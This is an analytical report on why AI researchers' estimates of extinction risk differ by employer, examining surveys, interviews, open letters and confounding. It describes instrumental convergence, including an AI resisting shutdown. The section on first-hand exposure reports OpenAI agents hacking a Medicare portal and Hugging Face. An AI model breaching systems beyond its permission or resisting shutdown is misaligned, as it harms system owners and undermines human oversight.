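Staff at AI safety organisations may give higher estimates because they know more about the arguments for worrying. In the two surveys that measured this, researchers who knew more about AI risk, or had thought about it more, were somewhat more worried, but the link is weak and neither survey shows that knowledge causes worry. Unlike selection, this explanation requires people to change their minds after learning the arguments. If it is right, working at a safety organisation can raise someone's estimate without biasing it, because the job involves studying those arguments.

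### Builders, risk specialists and forecasters

Expertise in building machine learning systems, in the arguments about catastrophic risk, and in forecasting is all relevant to estimating the probability of extinction, but a researcher may have one kind without the others.

People who build machine learning systems know what current methods can do and how they tend to fail. Most of them work at companies and universities, though some work at safety organisations.

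An engineer can have a long career without studying the arguments about catastrophic risk. One central argument rests on instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. An AI system whose goal is to run a factory can't do so once someone has switched the system off. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Staff at safety organisations, safety teams inside companies and a few university groups probably know these arguments best.

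Working at a company, university or safety organisation does not guarantee forecasting skill, which means giving probabilities that turn out to be accurate. Grace and colleagues list median estimates, from a 2022 forecasting tournament, of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, gave the lowest estimate, 0.38%. The AI specialists gave 3%, and 15 specialists in existential risks of all kinds gave 4.75%. The specialist groups were small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI specialists runs from 0.49% to 10%.

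Experience in AI research seems to make little difference to risk estimates. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 56% of respondents with 10,000 or more citations gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 54% among people with at least five years in their current field and 48% among those with at least twenty. The most experienced researchers may be slightly less worried, but they also differ from their junior colleagues in age and training.

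### Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether AI experts know AI safety vocabulary and how this relates to their opinions. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

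Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table leaves out "machine learning algorithms", which everyone knew at least a little about.

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
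| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals pursue similar subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for predicting categories | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Fitting a model by minimising its average error on the training data | 43% |
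| Markov random fields | A way to model how neighbouring variables depend on each other | 41% |

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term, but that figure is too low because 37% knew at least a little about it.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation describes how people train most machine learning models, yet 43% of these experts barely knew the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. So at least 14% of respondents accepted something like the idea while knowing almost nothing about the term.

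Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, based on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews. Field found two clusters of opinion:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** People who expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

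These are clusters of statements, so they show which opinions go together but don't show that experts divide into two camps. Among the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers, but the paper's conclusion describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong. The difference was clearer for scalable oversight. Of the people who knew that concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

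### Field's results by employer

Field also compared the average answers of safety researchers, academics and people in industry, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
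| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

These groups are very small, probably because only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey. Judging by the averages, they included about seven safety researchers, 14 people in industry and 55 academics. With so few people, a difference between industry and academia would have to be about 0.7 points to stand out from chance, and all the differences here are smaller. Industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but slightly less likely to call safety work a waste of time.

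On the first statement, the safety researchers' answers differ too much from the others' for chance to be a likely explanation. But most of these researchers came through one fellowship, so they may not be typical of the field.

Safety researchers could also account for the whole correlation between familiarity and concern. Suppose they make up 9% of the sample and their familiarity with instrumental convergence is two standard deviations higher than everyone else's. Given how strongly they rejected the first statement, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.24, even if familiarity made no difference among academics or people in industry. Field's correlations pool all respondents, so they may only reflect the gap between safety researchers and everyone else, which is the gap that knowledge was supposed to explain.

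The paper reports agreement with statements, not probabilities of extinction, so its results are not directly comparable with ESPAI's. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

### Researchers who had thought about the subject

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 9% to the extinction question, compared with 5% for those who had thought little or very little about them.

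These medians may exaggerate the difference, because people favour round numbers. The median among people who had thought a lot was 9%, so no more than half of them gave 10% or more. About 47% of all respondents did. Since people who had thought a lot made up about 41% of the sample, at least 44% of everyone else must also have given 10% or more. The share was therefore at most about six percentage points higher among people who had thought a lot than among everyone else, though the gap could be larger when comparing them only with those who had thought very little.

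This difference is small compared with the one between machine learning authors and safety organisations. The Summit attendees' median was 25%, nearly three times the median for ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot. Years of full-time study might have a much bigger effect than a lot of thought alongside another job, but ESPAI can't show whether they do.

### Two tables that contradict each other

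The preprint on the 2023 round also has two tables on prior thought and the outcomes of HLMI, and they can't both be right. The figures below combine the two tables.

| | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely good" outcomes more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely good" outcomes | 10% | 15% |
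| Median for "extremely bad" outcomes | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, the group's median must be above 10%, not 5%. The figures for "extremely good" outcomes are also inconsistent. A median of 15% means at least half the group gave 15% or more, but in the other table only 41% gave more than 10%.

Grace and colleagues reprint both tables unchanged in the journal version, so it doesn't settle the matter. But the survey's overall results show that the 71% is almost certainly wrong. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question, 38%, or just over 1,020, gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 10% or more. If the table's shares were right, about 1,000 of them would come from the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject and the 621 who had thought little about it. That would leave only about 20 among the other 970 respondents,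 or 2%, even though they had presumably given it a moderate amount of thought.

The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the 41% and the 71%. In that case, 41% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The combined share would be about 38%, the same as in the whole sample. The medians would also fit if "more than 10%" includes answers of exactly 10%, as it seems to elsewhere in the paper. Until someone checks this against the public data, the median of 5% is reliable enough to quote but the 71% is not.

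The correction makes the link between thought and worry much weaker. The gap would shrink from 37 percentage points to seven, which is still slightly more than chance would usually produce. People who had thought a lot about advanced AI would also be slightly more likely to expect extremely *good* outcomes (71% versus 68%). Thinking about advanced AI would then be associated with expecting bigger consequences, both good and bad.

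### What could explain the link?

Learning the arguments might make people more worried. Many people's first reaction to AI risk is that we could just turn the machine off. Instrumental convergence is a direct answer to that, but people who have never heard it can't have weighed it. Grace and colleagues accept that thinking more about a topic "presumably improves predictions about it".

Field tested this by having respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rate the statements before and after. Three passages warned about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Each passage had around 22 readers and took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the result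 suggests that one short text rarely changes an expert's mind.

Worry might instead lead people to study. A researcher who already fears that AI could end humanity has more reason to read about the risk than one who finds the idea silly. Grace and colleagues are cautious about their own result for this reason, noting that "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned". In that case, knowledge of the arguments is another sign that safety organisations attract people who are already worried. The corrected figures suggest a broader explanation, that people think about advanced AI because they expect it to have enormous effects, good or bad.

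The arguments may also persuade people because those people mostly read one side. People who know astrology's technical terms probably believe in it more than others do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Field took the safety terms from two reviews of the AI safety literature and didn't test whether respondents knew the main criticisms of that literature. Familiarity with the safety terms could correlate with concern across the whole sample even if researchers who knew both sides well were no more worried than those who knew neither.

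Under all three explanations, safety researchers would know more and worry more, and industry and academia would differ little if people in both sectors knew the arguments about equally well. In Field's survey, few people in either sector knew the more specialised safety terms. The equal medians in ESPAI therefore fit all three explanations, and the direction of cause and effect remains unknown. As a result, statistically adjusting an employer comparison for knowledge might remove part of the effect the adjustment is meant to isolate.

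### Are sceptical engineers better judges?

Engineers who discount the arguments may judge them better than people who study them full-time. The engineers know from daily work how AI systems behave, and the arguments may seem to describe machines unlike any they have built. One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another complained that one of the passages predicted the future by extending a trend line and ignored the possibility of a plateau.

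Whether existing methods can lead to AGI is partly a technical question, so engineers have relevant expertise. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could do so, and safety researchers were much more likely than others to think this. If the sceptics are right, the danger is probably further away than safety researchers believe. But AI has improved a great deal since the survey, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

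A sceptic can also have a good reason to reject a theory without knowing its vocabulary. A physicist, for example, can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without studying its design, because thermodynamics rules out all such machines. But machine learning has no comparable law that rules out an AI with dangerous goals.

Some researchers seem to doubt the argument itself, whether or not they know its terms. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Yet after reading a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

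Each side can attribute the other's opinion to ignorance. Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the safety literature more than they disagree with it. In ESPAI, 55% of the 671 people asked thought that concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues note that respondents may have been thinking of the general public, so the result doesn't necessarily show what they think of safety researchers.

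The main reply to the sceptics is that building a system doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. Those effects also depend on how companies use AI, how governments respond and whether anyone notices a problem in time. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, as saying that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Grace and colleagues say that specialists have often forecast poorly even in their own subjects, though they still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

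This reply applies to safety researchers too. Instrumental convergence describes how a catastrophe could happen without establishing how likely one is. Studying detailed scenarios might also inflate a person's estimate. ESPAI respondents gave inconsistently high answers when the question named loss of control as the cause, and someone who works on loss of control every day may make the same mistake.

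## Could the differences come from seeing frontier systems first-hand?

Staff at frontier companies see some evidence before outsiders do, occasionally months earlier, but there is very little data on how it affects their estimates of extinction risk. Anyone can learn the arguments about AI risk from books and papers, but exposure, meaning first-hand or confidential knowledge of frontier systems, depends on a company's permission. The most relevant study comparing frontier staff with academics has 25 participants and didn't ask them for a probability of extinction.

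### What staff can know before outsiders

Employees can use a new model while the company is still testing it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, so some of its staff knew what the model could do half a year before the public did. Staff may also see test results the company never publishes, hear about accidents, and know what it intends to build next.

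This lead may grow. In their interviews about automating AI research, Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models that could do that work. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. (The abstract says that 17 of 25 expected internal use, which is more than the detailed results show even if every mixed answer counts as internal.) The most common reason for keeping them internal, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing the model would help competitors. Participants in 10 interviews mentioned that a company can't use the same computing power for customers and for its own research.

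A case from 2026 shows how large the gap in knowledge can be. OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the dates below, based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

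| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency that runs the portal confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

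*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay in notifying his government. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

People at OpenAI knew about a break-in for at least 29 days while the portal's owner did not. If a survey had gone out in late August, a member of OpenAI's security team could have considered the incident when answering, but a professor couldn't have.

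But working at a frontier company doesn't guarantee this knowledge. OpenAI recorded the breach after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so its staff may not have known about it for most of the first 54 days. Employees on other teams may have learned of it from the news. Another OpenAI agent spent days hacking the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face's staff probably knew about that attack before most people at OpenAI did.

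### Interviews with frontier researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed (14%). Seven worked at frontier companies, defined in the paper as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found seven participants through papers on self-improving AI or related subjects and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study.

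Most of the frontier researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. The participants who had little concern about the risks were also mostly academics. Even so, 20 of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, so at least four of the nine academics did.

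With groups this small, chance could easily produce a difference. Suppose six of the seven frontier researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If all sixteen people were divided at random into groups of seven and nine, the group of seven would include at least six of those ten about one time in eight.

The method may also have exaggerated the contrast. For the charts that compare groups, the researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the interviews into categories. The example prompt in the appendix includes each participant's type of organisation. Stereotypes about frontier companies and universities could therefore have influenced how Claude classified ambiguous answers. Hiding the employer would have avoided this problem.

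The four former frontier researchers have seen frontier systems from the inside but no longer work for those companies, and their views on the path to automation were mixed. If exposure alone made people expect a clear path, most former staff should expect one too, unless their knowledge is out of date. But some may have left because they already had doubts, and four people are too few to show a pattern.

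Larger surveys have not filled this gap. ESPAI and LEAP group frontier staff with the rest of industry, and Bensinger's 2021 survey has only six answers from people at OpenAI. Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies, but these had eight and five participants and focused on bottlenecks and forecasts.

### A letter with more than 1,100 signatures

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62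 from Meta. Of the 1,134, 267 were anonymous. By the next day the letter had more than 1,200 signatories, and Fortune (2026) described the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

People with almost any estimate of the risk could sign this letter. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might want the tools as insurance, while someone who puts it at 50% might want to use them immediately.

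The number of signatures also depends on how many employees saw the letter, what share of them agreed with it, and what share of those who agreed were willing to sign. If 5,000 employees saw it and 1,000 signed, perhaps 20% agreed and all of them signed, or perhaps everyone agreed and only a fifth signed. A count of those who saw the letter and declined would at least show what share signed. Without it, the list shows only that 1,134 people were willing to support the request, which is still notable given how many of them hold senior positions.

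Signature counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic has almost three times as many signatures as Google despite being much smaller, but most Google employees don't work on AI and may never have seen the letter. Signing was also easier at some companies than at others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and OpenAI put out a statement supporting its aim, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some employees may have signed partly to please their managers. The list also includes people who aren't researchers, including sales staff, a recruiter and a content producer.

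### Coxon, Hubinger and other public voices

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his posts along with replies from two former colleagues. Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

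Coxon's word "could" fits almost any probability above zero, so Hubinger's estimate is more informative. It also suggests that he is much more worried than the typical ESPAI respondent. Fortune (2026) calls his figure close to the 10% median for ESPAI's 2022 question about losing control of AI. But Hubinger's estimate was for everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question had no time limit and included permanent disempowerment. Anyone who shares his view should therefore answer the survey question with a figure above 10% too, and probably well above.

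Some of these statements come from the same people, so treating the letter, the resignation and the interviews as separate pieces of evidence counts those people more than once. Coxon and Hubinger both signed the July letter, and so did Mary Phuong and Neel Nanda, who took part in Palisade's filmed interviews.

Public statements come from people who have a reason to speak and are willing to. An engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to announce it, and she wouldn't make the news if she did. Someone with a very high estimate may stay silent to protect her job. Publicly stated estimates could therefore be higher or lower than the typical one.

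After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report published in The Straits Times. The report draws on a dozen employees at several companies. It is good evidence that many people at these companies discuss the danger in private, but it can't show how many don't.

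Some people with inside experience disagree publicly. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable. In the article, republished by Scripps News, she also points out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, which limits how an AI could reach their controls.

### Would inside evidence raise or lower an estimate?

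Hubinger's reasons for concern show how seeing frontier systems first-hand could raise an honest estimate of AI risk. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, a process he says is moving faster than Anthropic expected. He also says the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning such a system. Staff can judge much better than outsiders how quickly AI is speeding up their own research and whether their employer has a plan that might work.

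One of the former frontier researchers in the study by Field and colleagues argued more generally that people inside the companies remember what the models were like two and four years ago, as well as sceptical arguments from those years that "just turned out to be false". This is reasonable, but the models he has in mind were mostly public soon afterwards, so an attentive outsider could have learned the same lesson. First-hand experience may have made the lesson more vivid without adding much information.

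Seeing frontier systems first-hand can also be reassuring. People who follow the news may know about the Medicare breach, but OpenAI's security staff also know how many of the billions of runs they reviewed were uneventful. Employees may see a model fail at ordinary tasks, or know that an alarming test result came from a contrived setup. A frontier researcher told Field's team that people wrongly imagine self-improvement starting suddenly one day, when it seems "much more gradual". Another thought that a threshold such as automated AI research might be "not that big of a deal".

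If seeing frontier systems first-hand were the main cause of worry, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic should be similarly worried, since both companies train frontier models. Coxon, who did the same kind of research at both, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". This is one person's impression, and the two companies' internal evidence may differ, but the contrast suggests that recruitment or company culture matters as well.

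Marks's remark about seniority fits the exposure explanation better, because senior staff usually have access to more information. In ESPAI, highly cited researchers were no more worried than others, but citations don't give researchers access to unreleased models. However, senior employees have also had more chances to leave, and some at Anthropic founded the company because they were already worried. Senior staff could therefore be more worried even if nobody learned anything alarming at work.

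Estimates of extinction risk also depend on more than knowledge of frontier systems. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that producing a deadly virus requires the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that existing laws control the materials for chemical weapons well. Developers don't learn much about any of this from working with an unreleased model. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, replied to objections of this kind that a superintelligent AI would find methods humans haven't imagined. If he is right, the most important question is whether AI will reach that level, and frontier staff may know more about that than Xing does. But a microbiologist at a university could have more relevant knowledge than most people at a frontier company if Xing is right.

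A rough calculation suggests that seeing evidence early explains little of the difference on its own. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of ESPAI, the mean on the general extinction question rose by a little under two points a year. If frontier staff typically see the same evidence six months before other researchers and respond to it in the same way, their estimates should be about one point higher. The gap would be larger if opinion moved faster in 2026 or if the most worrying evidence never becomes public, and smaller if some of the rise came from changes in who answered the survey.

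### Culture, shares and secrecy

A job that gives a researcher access to unreleased models also comes with colleagues, a salary and often shares in the company. All of these can affect her estimate of AI risk, so the difference in estimates between frontier staff and outsiders doesn't measure the effect of access alone.

The difference in workplace culture seems large. All the frontier participants Field and colleagues interviewed said their companies regularly discuss AI that improves itself and encourage these discussions. One was impressed that leaders raise such worries themselves. A doctoral student said that anyone in academia who raises such ideas risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

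Either culture could mislead its members. Researchers who talk to each other every day may adopt the same estimate without anyone checking it, so a hundred matching answers from one company might amount to a few independent judgements. Academics who fear ridicule may not think about the question enough to form a serious opinion. Several participants also said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to move from academia to frontier companies, which would give the companies a distinctive culture before anyone saw an internal model.

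OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within the next year, according to The Straits Times, so employees who warn about AI risks now may be risking a lot of their own money. This makes their statements somewhat more credible. However, some people see warnings from AI companies as a way to advertise powerful products. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* also reports this suspicion.

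Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether an estimate is based on private evidence. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter saying that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", The Hill reported. An employee can often reveal her estimate but not the test result that led to it. Outsiders who can't see her reasons may dismiss an estimate based on real evidence, or trust one that only reflects the opinions of her colleagues.

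### Why "industry" is a poor measure of exposure

In a survey such as ESPAI, most respondents who work at companies probably don't work at frontier companies, so they know only what they read about unreleased frontier models. Even at a frontier company, many employees never work with those models.

Suppose that a fifth of industry respondents work at frontier companies and half of those have seen important private evidence. Then a tenth of the industry group has seen it, and if it changes their estimates by 10 points, the industry mean moves by only one point. The evidence would have to change their estimates by about 29 points to move the mean by 2.9 points, roughly the smallest gap the 2023 survey could reliably detect. The equal medians for industry and academia are therefore almost no evidence about whether seeing frontier systems first-hand matters.

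The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest the same, although the numbers are very small. Participants from nonprofits and from other parts of industry mostly expected major obstacles on the path to automated research. Their views were closer to those of the sceptical academics than to those of the frontier researchers, even though a survey would normally put the industry participants and the frontier researchers in the same group.

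Some people outside AI companies also have exposure, because frontier companies let evaluators at nonprofits and government institutes test certain models before release. These evaluators usually have no shares in the company, though they may sign confidentiality agreements and need its goodwill to keep their access. They tend to see a model for a limited time and for particular tests, and may know little about the company's research plans. In a survey, they would fall under government or AI safety organisations, so if exposure raises estimates, it could also contribute to the high figures for safety organisations.

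Board members are another example. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term, the same week that OpenAI's nonprofit appointed him to its board, Ghaffary reports. His interest in the danger began long before the appointment that makes this look like an insider's warning. He wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

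## Why can a difference between employers not show which group is biased?

A survey gives each group's average estimate, which depends on several things that nobody has measured separately. If safety staff give higher estimates than machine learning authors, safety staff may be overstating the risk, authors may be understating it, or both groups may be wrong in the same direction, and the survey result would be the same in each case. An employer comparison can still be evidence against some claims, but usually only with added assumptions about selection, knowledge or exposure that the survey didn't test.

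### What makes up a group's average

Suppose that two groups answer the same question in the same month, and that both are large enough for chance not to matter. Each group's average is then a sum of four parts:

average answer = true risk + error from missing knowledge or evidence + shift from selection + employer bias

- The true risk is the probability that an ideal forecaster would give after seeing all the evidence anyone has today, including the private test results of AI companies. It is the same for every group.
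- The error from missing knowledge or evidence is how far the average is off because members of the group don't know some relevant argument or fact. An engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence may give too low an estimate. A safety researcher who rarely sees models fail at ordinary tasks may give too high a one.
- The shift from selection arises because the people who joined an employer, stayed there and answered the survey already held different views from other researchers.
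- Employer bias is the part that comes from money, career or loyalty.

Selection can make an average more accurate. If most researchers underestimate the risk because they lack some piece of knowledge, an employer that attracts worried people could end up with an average closer to the truth.

The formula uses means because the means of the parts add up to the mean of the whole, which isn't generally true of medians. Adding the parts is also a simplification, since a researcher who would otherwise say 3% can't lower her answer by ten points. Multiplying the odds might be more realistic. That would change the size of each part but not the number of parts.

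With two groups, there are seven unknowns: the true risk, which both groups share, and three other parts of each group's average. The survey provides only the two averages, and infinitely many combinations of the seven unknowns would produce them.

An employer comparison subtracts one group's average risk estimate from the other's. The true risk cancels out, so the gap alone contains no information about how dangerous AI is. The gap combines differences in knowledge, selection and bias. Surveying more people would measure it more precisely but would not separate those three differences. Adding a third group, such as academics, would not separate them either, because it would add three unknowns and only one average.

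Even if neither knowledge nor selection had any effect, a difference between the two groups' average estimates would prove only that their biases differ, not which group is biased. There are three unknowns, the true risk and the bias of each group, and two averages aren't enough to determine them. A reader could solve the problem by assuming that one group has no bias, but people usually disagree about that assumption.

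### Four situations with the same result

A perfect survey might find that machine learning authors average 10% and staff at AI safety organisations average 25%. These figures are illustrative, though they match the medians from ESPAI's 2024 round and the Summit survey. At least four quite different situations would produce them.

| Situation | True risk | Authors' average | Safety staff's average |
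|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff are biased upward | 10% | 10% | 10% + 15 = 25% |
| Authors lack relevant knowledge | 25% | 25% − 15 = 10% | 25% |
| Worried people choose safety jobs | 10% | 10% | 10% + 15 = 25% |
| Both groups are biased downward | 40% | 40% − 30 = 10% | 40% − 15 = 25% |

If safety staff are biased upward, a reader should ignore their higher estimate and use the authors'. If authors lack knowledge, the reader should use the safety staff's estimate, and authors would raise theirs once they had studied the subject. If selection explains the whole difference, safety staff are too worried, but their employers didn't make them so, and they would still say 25% if they worked elsewhere. If both groups are biased downward, even the safety staff's estimate is too low, perhaps because they lowered it to seem moderate.

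Splitting the difference doesn't help. It would give 17.5%, which is wrong in all four situations.

A true risk of 1% would also fit the two averages if both groups were biased upward, authors by 9 points and safety staff by 24. Any true risk from 0% to 100% fits if the other parts are free to vary.

These situations aren't equally plausible. Employers are unlikely to lower machine learning authors' estimates by 30 points on average, since many of them work at universities and presumably own no shares in AI companies. Selection quite plausibly plays some role. But readers make these judgements from what they know about careers and incentives, not from the two averages.

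People who argue about such a gap often choose a reference group without saying so. Someone who calls safety staff alarmist assumes that the authors are roughly correct, and someone who calls the authors complacent makes the same assumption about safety staff. The 15-point gap can't justify either assumption.

### Equal answers can hide a bias

In ESPAI's 2023 round, industry and academia had the same median on the extinction question, but this doesn't show that company researchers are unbiased. Suppose the true risk is 15% and some of the evidence for it is private. Academics haven't seen this evidence, so their average is five points too low, at 10%. Industry researchers have seen it, which raises their estimates by five points, but their financial incentives lower them by five, so their average is also 10%. The survey would find no gap, even though only the industry researchers are biased.

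The survey could easily have missed a moderate gap, so the two influences wouldn't have to cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence because the influences are unrelated, and nobody should assume it without evidence. For industry as a whole, the stronger objection is that most company researchers probably don't have private evidence about frontier systems. Offsetting influences are more plausible among frontier staff, who have both private evidence and shares in their companies.

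Academics and company researchers can share a bias without any coincidence, because both benefit when people value AI research. Many doctoral students also hope for a job at the companies where their former classmates work. If these incentives lower everyone's estimate by five percentage points, subtracting one group's estimate from the other's cancels the bias along with the true risk, and the survey finds no difference between the groups. A shared bias could also raise estimates if people throughout the field like to think that their work will decide the future of humanity.

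An employer comparison can therefore detect only biases that differ between employers. Looking for a bias that employers share would require comparing AI researchers with people outside the field. The 2022 tournament allowed such a comparison, and its superforecasters gave a much lower median estimate of extinction risk than its AI specialists. But superforecasters also differ from specialists in what they know about AI and in how they came to be in their group, so the same seven unknowns apply to that gap.

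### Why statistical adjustment doesn't solve the problem

Researchers often try to separate explanations like these by statistical adjustment, which means comparing only people who are alike in some other respect. A survey team might adjust for how much people have thought about advanced AI, since those who had thought more gave somewhat higher estimates in ESPAI's 2023 round. The team would compare safety staff with authors among people who have thought a lot about it, do the same among people who have thought little, and combine the results. Even if the gap disappeared after this adjustment, the employer might still make a difference.

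Whether that conclusion is correct depends on why people thought about the subject. Suppose that everyone who has thought a lot gives an estimate of 20% and everyone else gives 5%, regardless of employer. Among safety staff, 90% have thought a lot, compared with 40% of authors. The averages are then

safety staff: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%

authors: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

The gap is 7.5 points. It drops to zero once the team compares people who have thought equally much.

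In one scenario, people thought about AI risk as students, which made some of them worried and led them to apply to safety organisations. Prior thought is then a confounder, because it affects both where people work and what they estimate. The job has no effect on anyone's estimate here, so the gap of zero after adjusting for prior thought is correct.

In another version, safety staff had thought no more about AI than other researchers when they were hired, but their job required them to think about it, and this raised their estimates. If they had taken ordinary research jobs instead, only 40% of them would have thought a lot about AI, and their average estimate would be 11%. Prior thought is now a mediator, a step through which the job affects the estimate. The employer effect is 7.5 points, and adjusting for prior thought removes all of it. Every number in the survey is the same as in the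 story about students.

Adjusting for a mediator can still help someone measure employer bias rather than the whole employer effect, because it removes the effect of what people learned at work. But this works only if what they learned was balanced. If an organisation gives its staff reading from only one side, some of the bias affects their estimates through what they learn, and the adjustment removes that part too.

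Worry about AI can also lead people to think about it more, a possibility Grace and colleagues raise about their own result. Prior thought would then be a collider, a variable influenced by two others, here a person's job and level of concern. Adjusting for a collider can create a gap between groups that don't differ.

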